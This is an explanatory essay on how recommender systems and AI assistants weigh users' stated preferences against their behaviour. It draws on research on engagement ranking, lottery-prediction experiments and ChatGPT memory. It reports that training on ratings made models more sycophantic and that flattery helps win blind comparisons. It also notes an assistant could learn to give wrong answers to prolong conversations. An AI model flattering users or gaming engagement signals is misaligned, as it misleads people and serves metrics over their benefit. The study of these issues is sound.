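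Healthcare Economist's *revealed preferences* (2008), a short summary of the same paper, recommends giving more weight to choices people make after long experience, and giving their self-reports "some standing". Practice improves choices most when feedback is quick. People who rent videos learn to return them on time after paying a late fee. The student who reads solutions every night gets no such penalty until the exam, when the course is already over. Even quick feedback may not be enough to stop an impulse, since people can know they will regret something and do it anyway.

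### A model with two selves

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) ask what happens when a well-meaning platform learns from a user whose behavior conflicts with what they want. They compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host may refill the bowl out of kindness, while the guest hopes somebody will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

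Kleinberg and colleagues model a user with an impulsive self and a reflective self, who views items such as posts or videos one at a time. The reflective self gets an average value of v̄ from each item while it is still interested. Each item also takes time that would have been worth W elsewhere. After each item, the reflective self wants to continue with probability q. Once it loses interest, further items are worth nothing to it. But each item also has a probability p of hooking the impulsive self, in which case the user moves to the next item without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness".

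The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. The impulsive self then adds an average of p/(1 − p) more, each of which costs W and gives nothing back. So the expected session length T and the expected benefit S are

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If S would be negative, the reflective self foresees this and the user stays away, so both T and S are zero.

With v̄ = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, the user wants two items and gets a net benefit of 2 from each. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

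| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Items the user wanted | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (the user quits) | – | 0 |

A platform that measured only session length would count each increase as an improvement, even as sessions tripled in length, until the user abruptly left. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that when only moreishness (how strongly content tempts users to keep going) varies, the level that maximizes time on the platform leaves the user with no benefit.

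Longer sessions can also mean that the user is better off. Suppose the platform keeps p at zero and makes its content interesting for longer, raising q from 0.5 to 0.8. The user again views five items on average, as in the third row, but wants all of them and gets a benefit of 10 instead of 1. The platform therefore cannot tell from average session length which change it has made.

Moreishness is not always harmful, since content that is hard to put down may also be better. If each item's value rises with p, so that v̄ = 3 + 2p, the benefit in this example climbs from 4 to 5 as p goes from 0 to 0.5. It then falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.88 and the average session is between nine and ten items. A platform that kept raising p to lengthen sessions would therefore increase the benefit only until p reached 0.5.

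Time and benefit can also diverge without an impulsive self, when content takes longer to give people what they came for. Kleinberg and colleagues mention a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. In the numbers above, with p at zero, raising q to 0.8 and cutting v̄ to 1.5 lengthens the session from two items to five but lowers the benefit from 4 to 2.5. This case may be more important for an assistant. A tutor that spreads one useful hint over six messages will have long conversations with patient users, even if none of them are hooked.

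Engagement is a reasonable guide when no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value, because the content people spend longest with will then be close to the best for them. A platform needs other evidence to find out whether these conditions hold. It can survey users to check whether changes that lengthen sessions also raise satisfaction. It can count how many people come back, because long sessions among a shrinking group of visitors suggest moreish content. Or it can insert a break, which gives users who were only hooked a chance to leave, while those who still want more will carry on. If many people leave at the break, their sessions had been longer than they wanted.

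The model is theoretical, its numbers are not based on data, and it assumes that users can predict how much they will benefit from a visit. People who underestimate their own impulsiveness would keep returning even when visits left them worse off, so they might never quit, and the platform would miss that warning. The model also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the ones that count. Still, it shows that a platform that cares only about its users can harm them by assuming that they want whatever they spend time on.

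### Twitter's ranking in early 2023

Testing whether this happens in practice requires separating the effect of a ranking algorithm from users' deliberate choices. Emotional posts may get more attention simply because people follow emotional accounts. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) therefore compared two feeds for each of 806 users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. One feed had the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown. The algorithm chose tweets largely by predicting engagement such as replies, retweets and lingering. The other feed had the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

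The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more animosity toward the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Among political tweets, 62% of those the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. Readers also felt worse about their political opponents after reading the algorithm's selection. They reported more of all four emotions the survey covered, including happiness. The researchers had expected the algorithm to leave people happier and less angry, since a platform presumably wants them to return.

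Users rated the political tweets that the algorithm chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the chronological feed. Across all tweets, they rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations, so the algorithm wasn't failing its users in general. But this gain in stated satisfaction was small, while Twitter's own experiments had shown that the engagement ranking increased the time people spent on the platform.

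Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each user by keeping the ten tweets the user most wanted out of the roughly twenty the user had rated. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed, but more tweets that agreed with the user. Almost all of the fall in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side, which included the attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on opponents stayed about as common. The engagement feed had shown users more tweets from their opponents than the chronological feed had, 16% of political tweets against 11%.

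There were only twenty tweets to choose from, half of them selected for engagement, so they may have included few civil tweets from opponents. In a further analysis, Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favor of the less hostile ones. There were enough ties that this greatly reduced the divisive content and avoided the narrowing, while satisfying users' stated preferences just as well.

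### Replies and values on X

Research on the same platform has since pointed to a particular signal that misstates what users want. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users in September and October 2024 for *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, a brief report published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in August. The users filled in a standard questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as tolerance, tradition and hedonism. The researchers then measured the values expressed in posts from each user's "Following" feed and from the "For You" feed, which the algorithm assembles.

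Posts from followed accounts matched people's stated values, but X's algorithm was more likely to promote posts that clashed with them. The researchers attribute this to replies. In their Fast Company Middle East article, *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, they explain that people engage with many posts they agree with, mostly by liking them, but when people reply, it is often to object. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions but had an outsized influence on what the algorithm showed next, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026).

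A rare signal can dominate a feed if the algorithm gives it enough weight. Suppose a user likes 93 posts and replies to 7, and the algorithm counts each like as 1 point and each reply as 20. The replies then contribute 140 of the 233 points, or 60%. If most of those replies were objections, the feed will fill up with posts the user objects to, which will give the user more to reply to.

The study was observational, so it cannot rule out other reasons for the mismatch, and the algorithm has changed since. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed that the ranking had once favored replies. He said X had recently given replies to friends' posts 15 times more weight, which cut "ragebait" by an order of magnitude. If so, X improved its feed by interpreting one behavioral signal more carefully, without asking users about their values. That is encouraging for designers who have only logs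 to work with, but seeing that the signal needed fixing required knowledge from outside the logs about what an angry reply means.

An assistant that measured users' interest by how many messages they sent would mistake arguments for interest. Users who argue over a wrong answer send more messages than users who get the right one and leave, so the assistant would learn to be wrong more often.

### Feeds that follow stated wishes or researchers' aims

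If engagement is unreliable, a platform could rank posts by what users say they care about. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026, first released in 2025) built such a system in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, using the same 19 values. A language model labels the values each post expresses, the user gives each value a weight, and the system ranks the posts by combining the two. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, participants compared two unlabeled orderings of their own X feed and tried to identify the one that followed their values. They generally could, but it was harder when they had adjusted several values at once.

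The new order was almost unrelated to the old one. Across 188 feeds, the average Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.06. This measure is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. At 0.06, the two rankings order only about 53% of pairs of posts the same way. Stated values can therefore be turned into a feed that people recognize as theirs, but the experiments were not designed to measure whether people are better off with it.

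*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) reports a preregistered experiment with 6,488 people. The researchers built real-time recommendation systems that targeted either people's actual preferences or their ideal ones, meaning what they would ideally want to choose. The ideal recommendations got somewhat fewer clicks, but the people who received them felt better off, were more likely to say their time was well spent, and were willing to pay more. A company that compared the two systems by clicks would have picked the one that left users feeling worse off.

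The largest recent experiment gives less reason for optimism. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), 9,386 people installed a browser extension that could change their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for up to six months around the 2024 US presidential election. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives. Two promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of them also demoted insults and outrage. A third added political posts that defied party stereotypes, a fourth favored posts that a language model judged valuable to both Republicans and Democrats, and the fifth added news from reliable sources.

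Taken together, the alternatives had no detectable effect on well-being, which the researchers measured with five questions about things like feeling calm and waking up rested. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of the feeds with added news and with stereotype-defying posts. Polarization fell a little, by 0.027 standard deviations. Time on Facebook dropped by about 22 seconds a day and on Reddit by 12, while time on X rose by 19.

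All five rankings were based on researchers' ideas about what would be good for a divided society, not on what the individual user had asked for, and most targeted polarization rather than happiness. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, while most people scroll on their phones, so a change in overall well-being would have been surprising. Still, the experiment shows that moving away from engagement does not necessarily benefit the user. The extra time on X, alongside slightly worse reports overall, is another sign that people can spend more time on a platform without being more satisfied.

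### Is behavior the more honest record?

A skeptic can accept most of this and still argue that people who say in surveys that they want serious news are mostly flattering themselves, and that their clicks are a better record of what they want.

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) offer an example a skeptic might use in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*. They interviewed 20 American social media users aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality information but engaged with posts from sources that the news-rating service NewsGuard considers unreliable. The participants blamed the algorithm, which is a convenient explanation. To reduce the temptation to look good, the researchers had them design a feed for an invented person. The participants produced feeds of higher quality than one built for engagement and considered them more satisfying.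 Designing for someone else removes some of the motive for self-flattery, but it also changes the question, since people may well pick worthier reading for others than for themselves. The researchers also deliberately left out people who showed no gap, so their study can't be used to estimate how common the gap is.

The Twitter audit is harder for the skeptic to explain. Participants trying to impress the researchers should have asked for more tweets from their opponents and less abuse of them. Instead, they preferred tweets from their own side and left the attacks on opponents in place. They were also judging particular tweets, which gave them less room to idealize themselves than a question about whether they value open debate would. People who got extra news in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge reported slightly worse experiences, so survey answers evidently do not always favor the respectable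 option. However, that result also supports part of the skeptic's case, because it suggests that people may enjoy a worthier feed less than they expect to.

Khambatta and colleagues offer the most direct answer, since they gave people what they ideally wanted and then asked how it went. But that answer is another self-report, and people who have just described their ideals to a researcher may also like to say that an evening devoted to them was worthwhile. Better evidence would be an outcome that people don't produce to look good, such as whether they still use the service a year later.

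The behavior the skeptic cites is also less consistent than it sounds. On X, people's likes mostly fit their stated values, but their replies often did not. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that the people who publicly announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users. Someone who scrolls until midnight and then installs an app blocker has shown two conflicting preferences, and installing the blocker matches what they would have said in a survey. Behavior also depends on the system that records it. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) describes an experiment with nearly 5,000 X users in which turning on the algorithmic feed shifted people's political opinions, and the shift persisted after they turned it off.

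People's tendency to flatter themselves is a good reason to discount their broad claims about their own character, but a much weaker reason to ignore their verdict on a particular tweet or reply. A click accurately records what a person did at one moment, given the options on the screen.

The student's eight requests show only that on eight evenings the student preferred a solution now to more work now, which the student would readily admit. It would be more informative to know whether the student tries the next problem alone after reading a solution, or which they choose when the assistant offers both a hint and a solution. The instruction from Sunday is still in place, but this is weak evidence that the student stands by it, because keeping an old setting takes no effort, and most of the employees at those four companies kept theirs too.

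## Whether words or choices predict a user's decisions better

If both statements and choices can mislead, a designer may want to know which better predicts what the user will do next. Several recent experiments have given a model a person's statements, earlier choices, or both, and counted how often it correctly predicted the person's later choices. Models usually predict better from choices than from statements, but the difference is small or uncertain.

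### A test with lotteries

Ellis and Huang ran their lottery experiment with American adults between February and April 2026. Each subject first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. While still able to consult those choices, the subject then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them. Finally, the subject made 13 new choices between similar lotteries. Ellis and Huang analyzed 267 people, after dropping six who wrote useless prompts and 23 who had pasted text into theirs.

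For each subject, the researchers set up two Claude Opus 4.5 agents. One saw the subject's first 13 choices, and the other saw only the subject's prompt. Both predicted the subject's 13 new choices, and an agent's match rate was the share it predicted correctly. Subjects could earn a bonus from one randomly drawn decision, and three times in four that decision came from an agent. A careless prompt could cost them money, so the design largely avoids the hypothetical bias of ordinary surveys. Subjects did not know that their new choices would be used to score the agents, so they had no reason to make those choices match their prompts.

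| What the prediction used | Average match rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the subject | 65% |
| The subject's choices on two easy pairs | 68% |
| The subject's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the subject's 13 choices | 73% |
| The subject's 13 choices | 74% |
| The 13 choices, analyzed with a standard economic model of risk-taking | 75% |

Choices predicted decisions better than prompts did, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it amounts to less than half a decision in 13. The difference looks larger when compared with the baseline. An agent that knew nothing about the subject still predicted 65% of decisions correctly, because people agree about many lotteries. The prompt raised that by six percentage points and the choices raised it by nine.

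How well an agent did depended on which choices it saw. Two of the 13 pairs of lotteries were easy, for example because one lottery was plainly better. Five were hard, with similar average payoffs or many possible outcomes, and six tested for known departures from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. An agent that saw two choices from the hard group, or two from the group of six, did as well as one that read the prompt. An agent that saw two easy choices did not, presumably because nearly everyone makes them the same way. By the same logic, an assistant would learn little about a student who asks what a symbol means, but more about one who chooses a hint over a full solution.

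Results differed widely between people. The agent with the choices did better for 46% of subjects, the agent with the prompt did better for 28%, and they tied for the rest. The results depended heavily on how often a subject departed from expected utility theory. For example, many people prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but switch when both chances are divided by four, preferring a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. According to the theory they shouldn't switch, because both chances have shrunk by the same factor. Subjects could show up to four such departures. Among those who showed none, the two agents did about equally well. Each departure lowered the match rate by 4.1 points for the agent with the prompt and by 2.6 for the agent with the choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that such preferences have more dimensions to describe, whereas a choice reflects all of them without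 the chooser having to name any.

### Why the prompts fell short

They conclude that the gap arose largely because people struggle to put their preferences into words. Claude wrote prompts from the same 13 choices and under the same instructions as the subjects, and an agent using Claude's prompts did about as well as one that saw the choices directly. The subjects could look at those choices too but left much of the information out. Their prompts averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's. The subjects used words such as "highest" and "chance" five times as often as Claude, while Claude used "expected" and "value" seven times as often as they did.

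The subjects might have been able to write a better description. They had to stay on the page for only 60 seconds, and someone hoping for a bonus of a few dollars may stop after two sentences. If the problem was effort, an assistant could help by asking a follow-up question or two. The quality of the writing mattered. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a match rate of 71% when it acted on prompts it had written itself, no better than with the subjects' prompts, and 74% when it acted on Claude's.

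People can be wrong about what drives their choices, and writing more carefully will not help them with that. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people pairs of imaginary emails and asked which one they would rather have AI help them answer. The emails varied in urgency, the effort of composing a reply, the sender's importance and whether the matter was routine. On average, participants ranked urgency as the most important of the four factors, but urgency on its own had no effect on their choices. Only effort had a significant effect.

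The researchers then predicted the choices using different weights for the four factors. Weights based on participants' own rankings got 57.7% right, equal weights 58.9%, and weights based on behavior 61.3%. Participants' rankings therefore predicted their choices slightly less well than treating all four factors as equally important. But the differences are small. Out of 750 comparisons, the best weights got 27 more right than the worst. The average ranks of urgency and effort were also close, at 2.06 and 2.18, so the researchers' phrase "complete preference inversion" seems too strong.

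Some preferences are hard for anyone to describe. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 42 tasks, such as predicting which software changes a project will accept or which stories readers will vote for. They compared models trained directly on the texts and outcomes with models that could use only explicit criteria, such as whether a paper "compares to appropriate baselines". The explicit criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, law and journalism, but as little as 61% in fields such as creative writing and peer review. The study measured preferences that groups share and treated personal taste as noise, so these percentages don't apply to individuals. But they suggest that a student can describe how they want help with algebra more fully than a reader can describe what makes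 a story gripping.

*LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025), a study of individual readers, supports the same conclusion. Its 60 participants answered a survey about their reading habits and tastes, then chose one passage from each of 100 pairs, with each passage about 150 words long. A language model predicted 61.4% of their choices from a person's survey answers and demographic details alone, and the same share when given instead a profile that another model had written from 90 of the person's choices. For lotteries, a model could write a description from a person's choices that was better than the person's own, but for literary taste the description was no better than the survey.

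### How much personal evidence adds

Chung and colleagues also trained a small model on each reader's choices without turning them into words. It predicted 75.8% of the remaining choices, and about 70% when trained on only 15. The best model that used survey answers predicted 62% to 63%. On the face of it, choices beat words by much more here than in the lottery experiment.

Part of that lead comes from how the researchers scored the model. They trained it in ten rounds, tested it after each round on the same ten pairs of passages, and kept the best score. If you guessed ten pairs by flipping a coin and did this ten times, your best score would average about 74%. Rounds of training one model are not independent, so the inflation is smaller than this, but we can't tell from the reported results how large it is. A simpler model, trained on the same choices without this selection, got about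 62% right, about the same as the best model using the survey. Even if choices do have an advantage here, the survey may not have been a fair test of words. Chung and colleagues note that their questions may have left out important parts of people's taste, or that 60 readers may be too few for a model to learn how survey answers relate to choices. They also consider that the answers may really conflict with the choices.

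Chen and colleagues used PRISM, which has far more people but fewer ratings from each. They tried to predict which of two replies to the same message a person would rate higher. A pooled model, which applies the same weights to everyone, got 65.8% of pairs right. Neither adding people's stated priorities nor learning personal weights from their ratings in other conversations detectably improved accuracy. Adding demographic details and experience with language models lowered it by about half a percentage point. The largest gain from any kind of personal information was 0.13 points, or about one more correct prediction in every 770 pairs. A better pooled model, still without personal information, gained 1.11 points, or about one in every 90.

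The researchers also directly compared watching people's choices with asking about their priorities, in six ways. Watching predicted decisions clearly better in only one of the six, mainly because the stated priorities had made that prediction worse.

Participants still differed consistently in how much they rewarded response length, which had the strongest association with ratings of any measured feature. But the typical participant held only six conversations. When the researchers estimated each person's weights separately from each half of their conversations, the two sets of estimates were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02. Simulations showed that a correlation this low is expected with so little data, even when people really differ.

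Users' stated priorities did no better at recovering these differences. Their broad priorities did not predict how much weight they gave length, but their earlier requests for shorter answers did. A user who writes "too long" can thus convey something that is hard to infer from six conversations' worth of ratings. Written feedback was also the only addition that improved prediction by an amount distinguishable from zero, although this gain was also small, at 0.13 points. Written feedback may be able to improve prediction more than this, since the automatic rules used to find requests about length caught only about a fifth of those that a human reader found.

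A model's designers can also use evidence about individual users to change its replies, then ask those users whether they like the result. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries about two years after they first took part. Each participant wrote a message, saw replies from four models without knowing which was which, and picked a favorite.

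| Model | Share of first choices |
|---|---|
| Generic model | 22.0% |
| Generic or larger model given a written description of the user | 17.7% |
| Model trained further on all participants' pooled ratings | 28.5% |
| Model trained further on pooled ratings and adapted to the individual's own | 31.8% |

Most of the improvement came from learning what people in general like. Adapting the model to the individual added another 3.3 points, a gain of borderline statistical significance. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' results, although the small gain is more impressive here because the model used two-year-old ratings to write replies to new messages.

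The second row doesn't establish that describing a user to a model does harm, because the models also differed in how long their replies were. People tended to prefer longer replies, and the models with the descriptions wrote the shortest ones, averaging 262 characters against 306 for the generic model and about 355 for the other two. Once Kirk and colleagues accounted for length, the models with descriptions no longer did significantly worse in people's choices and rankings. These models were also fairly small, nobody had optimized their prompts, and some of the descriptions contained only demographic details. When participants saw what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected what they wanted, so their stated preferences had not gone out of date.

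### When words and choices point different ways

Most of the time, an assistant can follow either signal and do the same thing. The prompt and the choices led to different predictions for 25% of the lottery decisions with Claude and 28% with GPT-5.4. When Ellis and Huang gave the models both signals in these cases, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. They link this difference to training. They say that Anthropic's method, which trains a model on written principles, gives priority to a user's stated goals, and that OpenAI's use of human ratings does not do so in the same way. They did not test this conjecture, and the models differ in many other respects.

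The averages also show that the user's choices were only slightly more accurate than the user's words when the two conflicted. Each decision had only two options, so one of the conflicting predictions had to be right. If the predictions conflict in 25 of every 100 decisions and the choice-based agent leads by three percentage points overall, it must have been right in about 14 of the 25 and the prompt-based agent in about 11. Claude therefore tended to follow the slightly less accurate source. But always following the choices would still have been wrong in about 11 of the 25 conflicts, so that rule would do little to settle the student's case even if the lottery results applied to mathematics homework.

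The lottery experiment gives little support to a settings page that asks users whether an assistant should learn from what they write or from what they do. Subjects had to pick one of the two agents to act for them. Among those for whom one agent did better, 56% picked it, not significantly more than the 50% expected from guessing. Subjects mostly chose the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were poor. However, each of the 13 decisions moved an agent's match rate by almost eight points, so which agent came out ahead often depended on luck that nobody could have foreseen.

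### Predicting a user and serving a user

All of these tests measure how well a signal predicts later choices or ratings, or whether people pick the replies it leads to. That makes sense only if an assistant ought to match those choices and ratings. Scoring against later choices also favors earlier choices, because a person's habits and lapses are likely to affect both. If the student asks for solutions this week because they are tired, they will probably do so next week too.

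Whether words or choices predict a user's decisions better depends on what counts as a correct prediction. Suppose that over the next ten evenings, as over the last ten, the student asks for the answer eight times and wants only a hint twice. An agent that has learned from the student's behavior predicts a request for the answer every evening and is right 80% of the time. An agent that follows Sunday's instruction predicts a hint every evening and is right 20% of the time. Now suppose we ask the student each morning which they wish they had been given, and they regret five of the eight answers but neither hint. By that standard, the hint was right on seven evenings and the answer on three, so the first agent scores 30% and the second 70%.

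In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) imagine a "smart" pantry that restocks itself by observing what its owner eats. They write that such algorithms "predict one thing while hoping for another". Similarly, an algorithm trained to replace a radiologist learns to predict the diagnoses the radiologist made at the time, although everyone wants the diagnoses the radiologist would reach on reflection. If tired radiologists make systematic errors, predicting their diagnoses more accurately will reproduce more of those errors.

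Lottery choices may also be mistakes. Choices predicted better than prompts by the widest margin among people who often departed from expected utility theory. Theorists disagree about whether such departures are mistakes, and the match rate would be the same either way. If they are mistakes, the agent that saw the choices was better at repeating them, and a subject who wrote "pick the higher average payment" may have been served better by the agent that followed that instruction. If the departures express a reasonable dislike of risk, the agent that saw the choices served its subjects better.

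Ratings have a similar weakness. Kirk and colleagues found that further training on people's ratings made models more sycophantic, by half a point on a ten-point scale, and more inclined to act like a friend. People gave higher ratings to replies with either trait. Each extra point of sycophancy went with about 2.25 more points on a 100-point rating scale, even when replies were equally long and similar in other respects. A model can therefore win a blind comparison partly by flattering the judges. The researchers ask "preferred over what time horizon?", but their experiment could not answer this because participants spent less than an hour on it on average.

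Their results also show that there is no single preference to predict. People's ratings and the amounts they said they would pay identified the same favorite model 72% of the time. Both agreed with behavioral signals, such as which model a person spoke to first or how much they wrote to it, only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks among four models. A person's ratings and their ranking of the same four conversations gave the same favorite in 69% of cases. A system tuned to predict how much someone writes to each model could therefore do so accurately but often miss the model that person would say they preferred.

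Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* that deferring to people's choices does little about mistakes, while steering everyone toward the same option ignores real differences between people. They propose that algorithms instead act as "thought partners" that help each person get closer to reflective equilibrium, a philosophical term for the state in which someone's principles and particular judgments fit together after reflection. An assistant with this aim might show the student Sunday's instruction beside the eight requests and ask which they would like to revise. Judging whether this worked would require checking whether the student still stood by the revision some weeks later, which none of these experiments measured.

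Users may also care how an assistant learns about them, regardless of how well it predicts their decisions. Kirk and colleagues asked participants to rate the acceptability of six personalization methods on a 100-point scale. Methods that relied on what people deliberately told the system averaged 74, while those that inferred preferences from things like chat history or psychological traits averaged 53. Participants rated the inferred methods higher on usefulness than on comfort or control. Accurate prediction is still valuable to an assistant that doesn't simply do whatever it predicts the user will choose. If it expects the student to ask for the solution late in the evening, it can have the solution ready or suggest an easier problem an hour earlier.

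## How personalization methods use written preferences

Current assistants store a user's written preferences as text and give the relevant parts to the model with each new message. Researchers are also building systems that write their own descriptions of the user's preferences, represent the user's tastes as numbers, or try to infer why the user behaves as they do. For each system, designers must decide how much an instruction counts when the user's later behavior contradicts it, and they often don't state what they decided.

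### From the settings page to the reply

In ChatGPT, the student could put Sunday's instruction in two places. One is a text box for custom instructions. According to OpenAI's 2026 help page *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, this text applies immediately to all chats and can be up to 1,500 characters long on a free account or 5,000 on most paid ones.

The other is memory, which can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. If the student types "remember that I want to work problems out myself", ChatGPT can save this as a separate item, which OpenAI keeps until the student deletes it. ChatGPT can also infer the same preference, or the opposite one, from the student's chats, and what it infers can change over time.

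In June 2026 OpenAI began to roll out a memory system built on a background process it calls dreaming. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Dreaming*, the process combines many conversations into an up-to-date picture of the user, who can read a summary and correct it. The older list of saved memories tended to go stale, and the technology news site Thurrott quotes OpenAI as saying that its entries could contradict one another. The new process updates memories as time passes, so after a trip it changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

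The calendar settles that case but not the student's. After ten evenings, the picture might include a wish to work problems out, a habit of asking for solutions, or both, and the announcement doesn't explain how the process would choose what to keep. If it kept only the habit, the assistant could start offering solutions with no visible conflict, because the process would have dropped the instruction before the student typed anything. Text in the custom instructions box is safer, since the student controls it.

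A stored preference affects a reply only if it reaches the model and the model treats it as relevant. ChatGPT doesn't search a user's history for every reply, only when the added context seems likely to improve the answer. Custom instructions apply to every chat, but the model still has to decide whether they bear on the request. When OpenAI launched the feature in 2023, the programmer Simon Willison shared wording that another user had extracted from it. It told the model that the user's profile was "not relevant to 99% of requests" and to consider how closely each request related to the profile. OpenAI may well have changed this wording since, but it still uses custom instructions to teach its models to adapt "without overdoing it". How much an instruction affects replies therefore depends partly on training that the user can't inspect.

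Suppose the instruction does reach the model, and the student types "just give me the answer". The Model Spec, OpenAI's rulebook for its models, has a chain of command for conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Both instructions here come from the user. An earlier version of the Spec ranked explicit instructions above implicit ones at the same level, and then later ones above earlier ones. The student would get the answer under that rule, because both instructions are explicit and tonight's came later.

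The rule makes sense for most requests. Someone who asks for short replies in the settings and then for a ten-page report wants ten pages. But always favoring the latest message means ignoring an instruction like Sunday's in the only situation where it matters. OpenAI also says it intends to optimize for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", but we can't tell from this which of the student's messages is the better guide to their benefit. Models may also weigh the two messages differently, as Claude and GPT-5.4 did with written prompts and past choices in the lottery experiment.

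A list of sources below a reply may show the student that ChatGPT used a saved memory or a custom instruction, though OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete. The student can also correct the summary, or select "Don't mention this again", which makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but leaves the original source in place. ChatGPT has no separate setting for what to do when a request breaks a rule, so the student would have to write that into the instruction.

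### Learning a profile or a vector from behavior

Many users never write an instruction, so researchers try to learn preferences from what users do. In their survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish profiles that describe the person from profiles that record which replies the person prefers. They note that explicit preferences are often highly informative but scarce, so designers frequently turn to implicit ones.

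They also describe a loop in which the profile shapes the reply, the reply shapes what the user does next, and the system uses the result to update the profile. Once a profile suggests that a student prefers solutions, the assistant may offer them before the student asks. The student then has fewer chances to choose a hint, so the system collects less evidence that could correct the initial profile.

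The simplest inferred profile is a summary of the user's history that a model writes and a designer adds to the prompt. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, compare this with other methods on five writing tasks. They score each generated text from 0 to 1 by how many words it shares with what the user actually wrote. For news headlines, the original model scored 0.119. It scored 0.118 with a summary of the user's history and 0.141 with relevant passages from that history. Training on other people's headlines gave 0.200, and training a small add-on module on each user's own history gave 0.203. As with the PRISM ratings, most of the gain required no information about the individual. Individual training helped more with longer texts such as reviews, where it scored 0.319, compared with 0.289 for general training.

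Ma and colleagues' own method treats a user's history as if the user had given it a thumbs-up, and other users' histories as if the user had given them a thumbs-down. By itself, this would teach the model to avoid whatever everyone does, such as writing grammatical sentences, so the method subtracts an estimate of what users have in common. They report that it consistently outperformed the alternatives. If applied to the student's tutoring log, the method would count every solution the student received as approved, whatever the student thought of it the next morning.

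A system can also show the user two answers and learn from which one they pick. Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, use the standard logistic model for this. Each answer has a list of features, φ, and each user has a list of weights on those features, θ, called the user vector. The probability that the user prefers answer A to answer B is

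P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βθ·(φ_A − φ_B))),

where β measures how reliably the user picks the answer that suits them better.

Take β = 1 and two features, the share of the solution that an answer gives away and its length in hundreds of words. A full solution of 300 words has features (1, 3), and a hint of 100 words has (0, 1). Suppose the student's weights are 2 for getting the solution and −0.3 for length. The features differ by (1, 2), so the score is

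2 × 1 + (−0.3) × 2 = 1.4,

and the probability of choosing the solution is 1/(1 + e^(−1.4)), or about 80%. The model can also make predictions about answers the student has never seen. A bare answer of 20 words has features (1, 0.2), which gives a score of 2.24 against the hint and a probability of about 90%.

A common method learns the weights by adjusting them after each choice in proportion to the prediction error. With a step size of 0.1, choosing the solution changes the weights by 0.1 × (1 − 0.8) × (1, 2), or (0.02, 0.04). Choosing the hint changes them by 0.1 × (0 − 0.8) × (1, 2), or (−0.08, −0.16). If the user chooses the solution eight times in ten, these changes cancel, so the weights settle about where the model predicts the solution 80% of the time.

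This calculation leaves out Sunday's instruction because it isn't a choice between two answers. The model allows for mistakes, since a low β means that the user often picks the answer that suits them less, but it treats those mistakes as random. If the student chooses solutions mainly because it is late, nearly all the mistakes will be choices of solutions, and the model will count them as evidence that the student prefers solutions.

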